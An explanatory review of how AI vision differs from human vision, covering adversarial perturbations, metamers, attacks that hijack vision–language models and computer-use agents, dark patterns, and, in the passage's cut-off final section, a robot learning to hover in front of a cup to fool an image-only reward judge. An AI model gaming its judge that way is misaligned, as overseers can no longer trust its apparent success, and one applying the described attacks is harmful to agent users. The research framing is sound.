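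| Neural prediction | Responses of neurons in monkeys | Better at first, then worse |
| Damage ratings | How badly a distortion spoils a picture | Less human-like |

The damage ratings are the weakest evidence that models recognise objects in an inhuman way. A classifier works best if it treats a noisy image of a cat the same as a clean one. People can name the cat and also notice the noise, but training a network only to name objects does little to make it keep track of noise. Its poor score may just mean that it learned to ignore noise in order to name objects.

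Importance maps are more relevant to which cues a model uses, but they depend on how researchers calculate each pixel's importance. The model whose maps best matched people's was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which may itself make such maps easier to interpret. In the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained this way had a strong shape bias but coped much worse than people with ordinary distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in their accuracy.

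Patterns of mistakes are probably the most useful of these measures for someone supervising an AI system, because they indicate whether a person could guess where the system will fail. The trend on that measure has been mostly encouraging, but it seems to stall once models outperform people. The reversals Linsley and colleagues found are another reason not to assume that, without deliberate effort, better models will come to see as people do.

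### Clinical tests of commercial models

The University of Auckland researchers who found that AI systems could recognise the outline of a banana gave those systems 51 tests between August and November 2024. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from collections that clinicians and researchers use to assess vision, and the rest came from experimental psychology.

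Clinicians usually treat a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a sign of impairment. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude were each impaired on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable data, and Gemini on 16. If scores follow a normal distribution, a healthy adult would fall below the threshold on about one test in 50. But not all impairments are large. On tests where nearly all healthy people score close to 100%, the standard deviation is tiny, so a few mistakes are enough to cross the threshold.

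The models slightly outperformed people at recognising objects but were much worse at tasks that seem simpler, such as comparing line lengths, matching unfamiliar shapes and making out overlapping shapes. On two tests of matching partly hidden shapes, all three models did worse than guessing. Katherine Storrs, the study's senior author, calls this an "incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human" in Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026).

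Storrs suggests that the captions in training data name many objects but rarely give the exact size and position of lines. Another possibility is that the image encoder captures these details but the language model fails to use them, as in other experiments with vision–language models. Better captions might help in the first case, and further training of the language model in the second.

The results show that a model can be excellent at recognising objects and still lack basic visual skills. But all three models are now several generations old, so the newest models may not have the same weaknesses.

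### Do models see illusions?

An illusion is a mistake that most people make in the same way, so illusions are another test of whether a model sees as people do. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that networks trained only to recognise objects sometimes respond to illusions of brightness and size much as people do. Some illusions may therefore arise in any system that learns to process natural images efficiently, whether or not it resembles a brain.

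Vision–language models are harder to test, because their training data probably includes explanations of the famous illusions. If a model answers that two lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the picture and recalled the explanation. Researchers can tell these cases apart using images that only resemble illusions. One such image looks like a classic illusion in which equal arcs appear unequal, but one of its arcs really is longer. GPT-4o and a version of Qwen wrongly called the difference an illusion. The picture's layout acts like a spurious cue for the answer "equal".

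Motion can also produce illusions. After someone watches stripes drift to the right, a stationary object appears slightly too far to the left. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object ...*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) used this effect to separate where an object is from where it seems to be. They asked 22 people to watch drifting stripes, look at an object for a tenth of a second, and click where its centre had been. The reported positions after leftward and rightward motion differed by 0.33 degrees of visual angle, about two thirds the width of the full moon.

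The researchers then recorded neural activity in the IT cortex of macaques. They fitted a formula to estimate an object's position from activity recorded without drifting stripes, then applied it to activity recorded after the stripes. The estimates shifted in the same direction as human perception, by 0.84 degrees between the two conditions. The effect differed by direction of motion and was statistically significant only after rightward motion.

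Networks that process each image separately can't show this illusion, because the earlier stripes have no effect on how they process the object. The researchers therefore made the units in five such networks respond more weakly with use, as neurons do, but the networks' estimates of the object's position still moved by less than 0.002 degrees. Two networks designed for video were a fairer test because they take earlier frames into account. Their estimates moved by 0.019 degrees or less.

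The networks did show the illusion when the researchers altered their activity using a pattern taken from the monkeys' neurons. This shows only that the networks' internal activity can represent the shift, because the added pattern already contained it. The networks were research models such as AlexNet and SlowFast, and none were vision–language models, so the range tested was narrower than the title's phrase "current artificial vision networks" might suggest.

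Whether a vision system should share a human illusion depends on the task, although Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents the missing illusion as a gap that human-compatible AI needs to close. Yang and colleagues note that radiologists benefit from an illusion that exaggerates the contrast at edges, so a similar bias might help a machine that reads scans. A robot that picks up objects needs their true positions, but the missing illusion would be useful to a system that has to predict where a person will see an object or reach for it.

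## Images computed to separate human from machine perception

The experiments described so far used photographs, some altered in ways that researchers chose in advance. A computer can also search for images on which a model and a person disagree. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's parameters.

Images can be computed to separate human from machine perception in two opposite ways. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that people barely notice but that alters the model's answer. A model metamer is an image that the model treats as equivalent to a natural one but that people often can't recognise.

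### Why tiny changes can add up

Researchers usually limit how much each pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 255, and call this limit ε (epsilon). The usual search method, projected gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would favour the wrong answer. It changes every value slightly in that direction, brings any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeats.

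A simple model shows why this works. Suppose a label's score is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size w that may be positive or negative. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × ε × w. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is √150,528 × ε × w. The computed change is therefore about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

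### A training set that looks mislabelled

Perturbations might exploit flaws in a particular network, or they might exploit patterns that really do help to classify photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet:

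1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, "deer" for every cat).
3. They perturbed the photograph slightly, so that the network put it in the target class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

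To a person, the new training set is full of cats labelled "deer". The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what people see in the pictures would label every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% means the network learned a good deal about real deer from changes people can hardly see.

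Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A feature with an average of 0.2 helps classify ordinary photographs, but if perturbations can lower that average by 0.5, it falls to −0.3 under attack and the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust.

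"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Training gives no special status to features that people recognize, such as a tail or an ear. The network learns patterns that do predict the label, but some of them can be altered by changes that people consider too small to matter. This also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same features. These non-robust features are a harder case than the grass behind a cow, because they still predict the label in new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test set will not expose them.

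### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the experiment. Goh found that perturbations towards a random target can add a little of the target's visible features, which explains a small part of the random-target result. He found no evidence of this effect with the fixed rule.

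Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful features. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one network but not other networks trained for the same task. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations. A network trained on them with the fixed rule classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations in the same set-up.

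Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to claim that fixing them would not be enough. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues estimated how common each kind of perturbation is by showing perturbed images to four copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting points. They treated a perturbation as a likely bug if it hardly affected the copies. By their loosest threshold, likely bugs made up 64% of successful perturbations at ε = 1, 40% at ε = 3 and 0.2% at ε = 8, so each side was right about perturbations of a different size.

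Another objection is that non-robust features are only useful in a narrow sense. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made training images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. With non-robust features, a network trained on labels kept 65% of its usual accuracy, but a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, kept only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. The researchers compare non-robust features to shortcuts. However, they extracted the features from networks trained on labels, so it isn't surprising that the features suited that kind of training best. Even if non-robust features are shortcuts, networks rely on them and people don't.

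Non-robust features may also be closer to what people perceive than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

A different explanation is superposition, the overlap between the patterns a network uses to represent different features. ResNet-18, for example, calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers, so the patterns for different classes have to overlap. An attacker can exploit this by slightly activating many unrelated features whose patterns overlap with the target's. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that attacks on small artificial networks closely matched the ones they predicted from the overlaps. The share of attacks that transferred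 between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more alike. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think it may be the main cause, and argue that it could also explain the mislabelled training set.

A network could have a fairly human concept of a deer and still be easy to fool if other concepts interfere with it. Vulnerability to perturbations would then be weak evidence about which cues the network uses on ordinary photographs.

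### Images that only the model recognises

Metamers test whether a model's internal activity represents what people see. The idea comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing a natural image. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Later stages depend only on earlier ones, so they matched too, and the network gave the new image the same label. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the new image as well.

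People chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the early stages of most networks looked like the original image, and people recognised them. People's accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised their own metamers about as well as natural images at every stage. This happened in all ten of the standard networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, and training on painted photographs, which raises shape bias, did not help.

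Some loss of detail is unavoidable. The last stage of ResNet-50 before the labels has 2,048 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the input image, so a huge number of different images must produce the same activity. Given an image of a bear, a human-like network would discard details such as the bear's exact position, and the other images that produce the same activity would still show bears.

Three of the first five networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting activity in primate brains. A good match to brain activity on natural images therefore doesn't establish that a network represents a bear as people see it, since an image that looks like static can produce the same internal activity. Likewise, an engineer who has tested part of a network only on photographs can't be sure that it is a "bear detector". But the result doesn't show that the network relies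 on static-like patterns when it processes a photograph of a real bear. Feather and colleagues point out that passing the test would prove little, because a program that copied its input would pass.

Most networks couldn't recognise one another's metamers either, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of the difference between people and a network is therefore specific to that network. People may have metamers of their own, which nobody can compute without the brain's parameters. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because changes to training and architecture made the networks' metamers much easier for people to recognise.

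*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matched to several models at once were more recognisable, as one would expect if different models have different quirks. Vision transformers were an exception, as groups of them trained to resist perturbations could produce images that looked natural but still scored low on recognisability.

### Perturbations also affect people slightly

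In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. They first blurred the networks' input as the eye does. With ε = 32, the changes were visible, but anyone who took time to look still saw the same object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

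A perturbation could make a picture harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations upside down. People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. In another test, neither answer was correct (for example, the picture showed an airplane and the choices were cat and dog), and people chose the answer the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of one picture, such as an omelette, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people's choices matched the networks' 52% of the time, which, with hundreds of participants, was reliably above chance. The choices of a network not used to make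 the perturbations matched 85.3% of the time.

So people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as machines, but give them far less weight. The question about the omelette has no right answer, which lets a very weak influence decide the choice. When people named what was in a single perturbed picture, they made few mistakes, even at ε = 16.

Researchers disagree about how well people can anticipate a machine's labels for more visible adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people often can, even when the images look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and machines was weak, and fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. It attributes the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

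### What adversarial training changes

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that any perturbation δ within the limit can cause:

average over images of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

During adversarial training, a non-robust feature hurts more than it helps, because the perturbation can make it indicate a wrong label. The network therefore has to rely on features that survive small changes. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a human preference on what the network learns. The discarded features were useful, so accuracy on ordinary photographs falls. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8% and raised accuracy under attack at ε = 8 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Altering the features that copies of a network share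 took a change of about 13 levels per pixel, up from about 3.

Adversarial training also makes a network's features easier for people to interpret. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had much more recognisable metamers, while training on random noise of the same size didn't help. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained networks, which may be part of the reason.

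Resistance to perturbations is not a good measure of human-like vision, however. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images, and among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Geirhos and colleagues found that these networks also perform poorly on some ordinary distortions. It is a separate question whether making a model more human-like in other ways helps it to resist perturbations.

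### Vision–language models

Current vision–language models have the same weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked several open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, with image changes too small for people to notice. The attacks were designed either to disrupt the model's description of a picture or to make it give a specific, unrelated one. They were computed using only the image encoder, so an attacker doesn't need the much larger language model. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) also describes replacing a model's report with one the attacker chooses, using changes of at most 4 levels per pixel.

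Changes other than noise can also fool a model. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) found that vision–language models are vulnerable to distortions that resemble wrinkles in a surface. An attacker doesn't always need access to the model, either. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) describes earlier work in which image and text pairs designed to fool CLIP or BLIP also made other models, such as MiniGPT-4, give answers the attacker had chosen. These are mostly open research models, so the results don't show how easily someone could attack the largest commercial models in the same way.

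### Worst cases and ordinary use

A successful search proves that a person and a model disagree on some image, but it gives almost no information about how common such images are. For example, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled networks not used in making them between 57% and 89% of the time. When turned upside down, the same perturbations changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. A camera is very unlikely to produce the effective pattern by accident, and just as unlikely to produce a metamer that looks like static.

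Tests on unaltered photographs, such as those with unusual backgrounds, are much better evidence of errors in ordinary use than computed images are. The worst case matters most when someone has a reason to look for it. For example, a seller might edit a product picture to sway an AI shopping agent.

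## Agents using screens and roads designed for human eyes

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates websites and programs for a user by clicking, typing and scrolling. Designers build those websites and programs for human vision. They use contrast to make the important button stand out, and put a price close to its product because people see nearby things as a group. They also rely on conventions, such as the small cross that closes a window. Road engineers do much the same with white lines on dark tarmac, rows of cones and red octagonal signs.

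An agent that relies on different cues from a person may spend its user's money on the wrong thing.

### How an agent receives a page

An agent can receive a web page as a screenshot, as code or as both. With a screenshot, it gets a grid of pixels and gives the coordinates of the point to click. The code may be HTML, the text from which a browser builds the page, or an accessibility tree, a shorter list of buttons, fields and text that mainly serves screen readers for blind people. Some agents use both the screenshot and the code: a program finds the clickable elements in the code and draws numbered boxes around them on the screenshot, and the agent picks a number.

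Agents can fail on the same page whether they use screenshots or the accessibility tree. In an example from *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a privacy notice covered a flight-booking form. An agent working from screenshots recognised the notice but kept clicking in the wrong place until it ran out of steps. An agent working from the accessibility tree didn't detect that the notice blocked the form, and tried to use the controls behind it. The paper proposes a compressed tree that keeps this kind of visual context. On business software, *EntWorld* (2026) found that agents did best with a screenshot and a tree together and worst with screenshots alone, even though the trees were often incomplete. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models make better use of the fuller HTML.

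Screenshots are the only form of input that every device can supply, so *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks using screenshots alone. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. The three leading models beat people on Linux, but on iPhone software the best model scored 33.5 percentage points below people. The best agents can therefore use many interfaces from pictures alone. Much of what follows concerns how they choose between things they can already see.

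### One purchase from screenshot to click

Suppose that a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest bouquet of flowers for under $30. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, give a similar task as an example, with a box for premium shipping that the shop has already ticked. The agent's use of cues could change the outcome at several points:

1. The first screenshot shows only the top of the results page. An agent that favours whatever comes first may never scroll down to the cheapest bouquet.
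2. The agent compares the bouquets. A large photograph or a coloured background may sway it, especially if the user asked for a "nice" bouquet instead of the cheapest.
3. A pop-up covers the page. The agent has to find a faint cross in the corner.
4. At the checkout, the agent has to notice the ticked box and untick it.
5. The agent turns its decision into coordinates. If it misses by a few pixels, it may press the button next to the right one.

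The purchase can also go wrong even when the agent sees everything correctly. It may read all the prices and forget one, or see the ticked box and assume the user wants fast delivery.

### What attracts an agent's click

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an item's appearance matters when its content stays the same. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed the look or position of the first item in 48 ways. Four agents then browsed each version 50 times.

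OpenAI's agent clicked the original item 36.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% when the item had an orange background and 5.5% when it was in a sidebar. Changing the background colour raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points across all the agents and seven colours. Larger items also got more clicks, and items further down the page got fewer.

Earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues found similar habits in people, who notice bright colours and large elements and tend to overlook banners and sidebars. Blurring an item's photograph hardly affected the agents, whereas people are sensitive to blur. Blurring the whole item, including its text, made the agents click on it much less often, so they probably chose mainly by reading. But the experiment had no human participants, so the comparison with people relies on studies of other pages. Three of the four agents were also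 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Editing a picture until a model chooses it

Photographs matter much more when a model has little other information. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked which product to buy, which hotel or house to pick, or which job candidate to hire. They started with 100 pictures for each of the four tasks and tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

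An image generator first edited each picture under a simple instruction, such as to keep the same product and make it more appealing. The researchers then improved the instruction over many rounds. In their main method, two versions of the picture compete:

1. A vision–language model acts as the judge. It compares the two versions three times, each time in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same picture both times.
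2. Another model rewrites the losing version's editing instruction, using the judge's reasons, and the generator makes several new pictures.
3. The best of these replaces the loser, and the next round begins.
4. The process stops when the votes are nearly even, or after 30 rounds.

These edits are unlike the adversarial perturbations of the previous section, because anyone can see them.

A picture that is no more attractive than its rivals wins 50% of its comparisons. The simple edit raised a picture's chance of winning by about 20 to 40 percentage points over the original, and further rounds often added another 10 to 30 points. The researchers had a model describe what had changed and group the changes into themes. Successful hotel pictures gained plants, velvet chairs and warm light. Houses appeared at twilight with tidy gardens and no power lines. Job candidates got business suits, office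 backgrounds and smiles. Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms, sometimes with a hand using them.

The researchers checked these themes by having the generator apply them directly to new pictures. The results beat the simple edit on three of the four tasks. The exception was products, probably because themes that suit one kind of product, such as a backpack, don't suit another, such as a bed.

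Some of the edits changed the item being offered. A house with a new pool or patio is a better house, and choosing it is reasonable if the picture is accurate. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy, so the figures overstate how much appearance alone influenced the models' choices.

People also preferred the edited pictures. In an online study with 154 participants, the original pictures won 29% of their comparisons, the simple edits 59% and the final versions from the main method 66%. A shop that edits its photographs for AI agents would therefore attract human customers as well, and a preference for the edited pictures is not in itself a sign of machine vision.

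People and models differed more when choosing between the final pictures from three editing methods. In the second method, a new picture has to beat the current best one. In the third, a model repeatedly revises the instruction based on a written critique, without checking whether each new picture wins. The table shows how often each method's pictures won.

| Who chose | Two versions compete | New picture must beat the best | Critique only |
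|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 77% | 60% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 63% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 68% | 28% |
| People | 52% | 48% | 51% |

The models strongly preferred pictures that had won contests judged by a model, while people had no clear preference. This suggests that repeated editing produced features that appeal to models in particular. But a choice rate depends on both how strong a preference is and how consistently it is followed. A model that answers consistently will choose a picture it slightly prefers 100% of the time, while a person with the same slight preference may waver and choose it 55% of the time. The models' preferences may be closer to people's than they appear in the table.

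As a defence, the researchers also had an image model even out irrelevant differences, such as lighting, before the choice. Three passes reduced the edited pictures' advantage but did not remove it.

### Separating the product from its label and position

If an agent chooses the product at the top left, with the label A, it may like the product, the position or the letter. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, separated these in a November 2026 study of vision–language models as synthetic shoppers, which market researchers use in place of human respondents. They made pictures of shelves with 12 products labelled A to L. Each product appeared in all 12 positions, and the letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random. The researchers then fitted a formula in which each product's chance of being chosen is:

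P = exp(letter effect + position effect + product effect) / total of the same expression for all 12 products

All three commercial models favoured the letter A. Compared with an average letter, it multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna. Among 12 equally good products, one that was 8.8 times as likely to be chosen as each of the others would win 44% of the choices (8.8/19.8) instead of 8%.

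The models also favoured the top shelf over the bottom one, with odds ratios of about 1.9 to 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people in earlier shelf studies. People favour the centre of a shelf over its sides, but the models showed no clear preference for it. When the researchers turned the pictures upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When each shelf came as a separate picture, both favoured whichever came first. Their preference therefore seems to depend mostly on the order in which they receive the image, rather than on the shelves themselves.

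The models found a named product on at least 93% of shelves and a product with a given price on at least 99%, so poor vision doesn't explain these biases. When the researchers described a need that only one product met, the models chose it 90% to 96% of the time, regardless of its position or letter. They also ignored prices they could read until the researchers told them to shop on a budget. The biases matter most when the instruction leaves the choice open, as "buy a nice bouquet" does.

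Realistic behaviour overall can hide such biases. Given a household's past purchase rates, synthetic shoppers based on the same models predicted the kinds of goods the household would later buy about as well as one of its own past trips did. Kim, Baek and Lee propose measuring the letter and position effects once for each type of image and subtracting them. On photographs of real shelves, this cut the share of Qwen3.8-Flash's choices that went to the first letter from 37.3% to 10.0%, compared with 9.0% for an even split. The same correction could also help web agents that pick numbered boxes, although the study didn't test them.

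### Designs meant to mislead people

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices against their interest. Designers aim them at weaknesses in human attention and judgment, so they offer a natural comparison between people and agents. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added nine types to 55 live websites, including Amazon, Starbucks and UPS, using a browser extension that altered the pages as they loaded. Its 313 tasks led users to the altered parts.

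Twenty-nine people did some of the tasks, and 25 of them said afterwards that they had believed the designs were the websites' own. The researchers also tested five agents, of which three received page code and screenshots and two received only screenshots. The table shows how often each group avoided the trap.

| Dark pattern | People | Agents with code and screenshots | Agents with screenshots only |
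|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy (unwanted option looks more prominent) | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced action (unwanted step seems compulsory) | 92% | 91–92% | 83–85% |
| Fake social proof (invented popularity) | 91% | 93–94% | 93% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Confirm shaming (guilt about saying no) | 85% | 88–94% | 83–97% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
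| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
| Preselection (option already ticked) | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |
| All types | 67.5% | 64–68% | 62–64% |

People and agents mostly fell for the same designs. Both resisted emotional pressure and conspicuous buttons, and both missed hidden fees and boxes that were already ticked. The figures for hidden information are hard to interpret because users counted as falling for it if they never clicked a line that revealed an extra fee. A user asked only to add an item to the cart had little reason to click that line.

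The form of the input seems to matter most for pop-ups and disguised advertisements. Two of the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The one given page code as well as screenshots avoided 93% of pop-ups but only 47% of disguised advertisements. The one given only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-ups and 84% of disguised advertisements. In recorded runs, Guo and colleagues found a likely explanation for each difference. Some pop-ups had a hard-to-see close button, but the software that read the code drew a box around it. With a disguised advertisement, the same software drew a box around the fake button and left out the word "Advertisement" just above it. A person sees the word and the button as one group, but the box separated them.

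This explanation is plausible but not proven. The two agents differed in more than their input, and each figure comes from only about 30 tasks. On pop-ups, the difference between people and the screenshot-only agents is six tasks out of 29. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between people and an agent on any single type of dark pattern was statistically significant.

DECEPTICON found agents much more vulnerable than SusBench did. On 600 generated tasks, dark patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. People fell for a similar share of the traps in SusBench, 32.5%, so the disagreement is about the agents. One reason may be that Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt a first version of each task, and their software used the result to make the dark pattern harder to resist, which could favour designs that work on agents. However,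 agents also did worse on 100 tasks from real websites, falling for 55% to 71% of the traps, compared with 33% for people.

Differences in instructions may be another reason why fake popularity fooled agents in 60% to 94% of the DECEPTICON tasks that used it but in under 10% of those in SusBench. Some DECEPTICON tasks ask for the "best" product, and an agent choosing one may reasonably treat popularity as evidence. In SusBench, the false claims encouraged users to accept something they hadn't asked for, such as a free trial.

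Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models were easier to manipulate. Dark patterns succeeded against the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL 38.5% of the time and against the largest 73.7% of the time. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and an agent that fails before it reaches a dark pattern can't be manipulated by it. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined whether a person watching the agent would catch these mistakes.

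### Failures of seeing, planning and clicking

An agent that buys the wrong bouquet may have misread the page, but there are other possibilities. *OSReward* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of error, which the bouquet can illustrate:

- Perception: the agent reads $39 as $29.
- Planning: it reads every price correctly but stops before the second page of results.
- Action: it decides on the right bouquet and clicks beside it.
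- Memory: it forgets a lower price that it saw earlier.

The agent's written reasoning can help tell these apart. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a missed click as an aiming error only if the reasoning names the right target. This works as long as the reasoning accurately describes what the agent was doing.

Perception is probably not the main problem. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) sorted 80 failed runs of a GPT-5.4 agent that worked from the screen. The agent failed to carry out the steps of the task in 61.3% of them, and failed to navigate or locate a control in 38.7%. Even some failures in the second group may come from not knowing the program, since a person new to it can also look in the wrong menu.

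Dark patterns can exploit reasoning as well. In one DECEPTICON task, a pop-up urged users to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the message as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a sign of quality and bought the advertised one, although it had read the words correctly both times. Another agent recognised that a question about sharing personal data was a deceptive double negative, worked out what it meant, and still gave the wrong answer.

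Ordinary disruptions also cause several kinds of failure. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 tasks, with and without disruptions such as overlays, slow loading, incoming calls and inconsistent labels. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The disruptions reduced the number of passes by 13.8% to 78.6%, depending on the agent. An overlay can hide a button from view, but slow loading mainly tests whether an agent waits and looks again, so not all of these losses are evidence about vision.

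In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks on 19 models by placing harmless-looking icons on screenshots to draw clicks away from the right target. Against the most robust models, carefully chosen icons worked 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as random ones. Icons chosen to fool one model fooled others almost equally well. After a first success, models clicked the planted icon in over 15% of later trials, compared with under 1% for random icons. The weakness is widely shared, but as with adversarial perturbations, these rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the icons were chosen to make them fail.

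### Robots and roads

Streets have no source code to read, as web pages do, so robots and cars depend more heavily on cameras and other sensors. The experiments with web pages don't measure how often cars misread roads, and many self-driving cars also use radar, laser scanners and detailed maps. But the same distinctions apply to, for example, a car that drives between two cones closing a lane. It may have failed to detect the cones (perception), detected them as separate obstacles with a gap between them (grouping and convention), or understood the closure and chosen a bad way around it (planning). The car could take the same path in all three cases, so telling them apart would require a record of what it detected and planned.

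## When the reward comes from a judge looking at images

Developers often train an agent by scoring what it does and adjusting it to score higher. The scores can come from people who watch videos of the agent or from a reward model, a model trained to score behaviour. In both cases the judge may see only images, and the agent learns to do whatever looks good in those images.

### Different states, same picture

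Suppose a camera shows a robot's hand covering a cup. The hand may be gripping the cup or hovering in front of it, and a judge who sees only this picture has to give both the same score. Say the judge gives this picture 0.8, because a real grip seems likely, and gives any other picture 0. If the robot's attempts to grip work 30% of the time and its attempts to hover work 90% of the time, gripping scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average and hovering scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training will favour hovering, and having the judge score more pictures from the same camera won't change that.

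Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general version of this. They assume that a person comparing two videos prefers A to B with probability:

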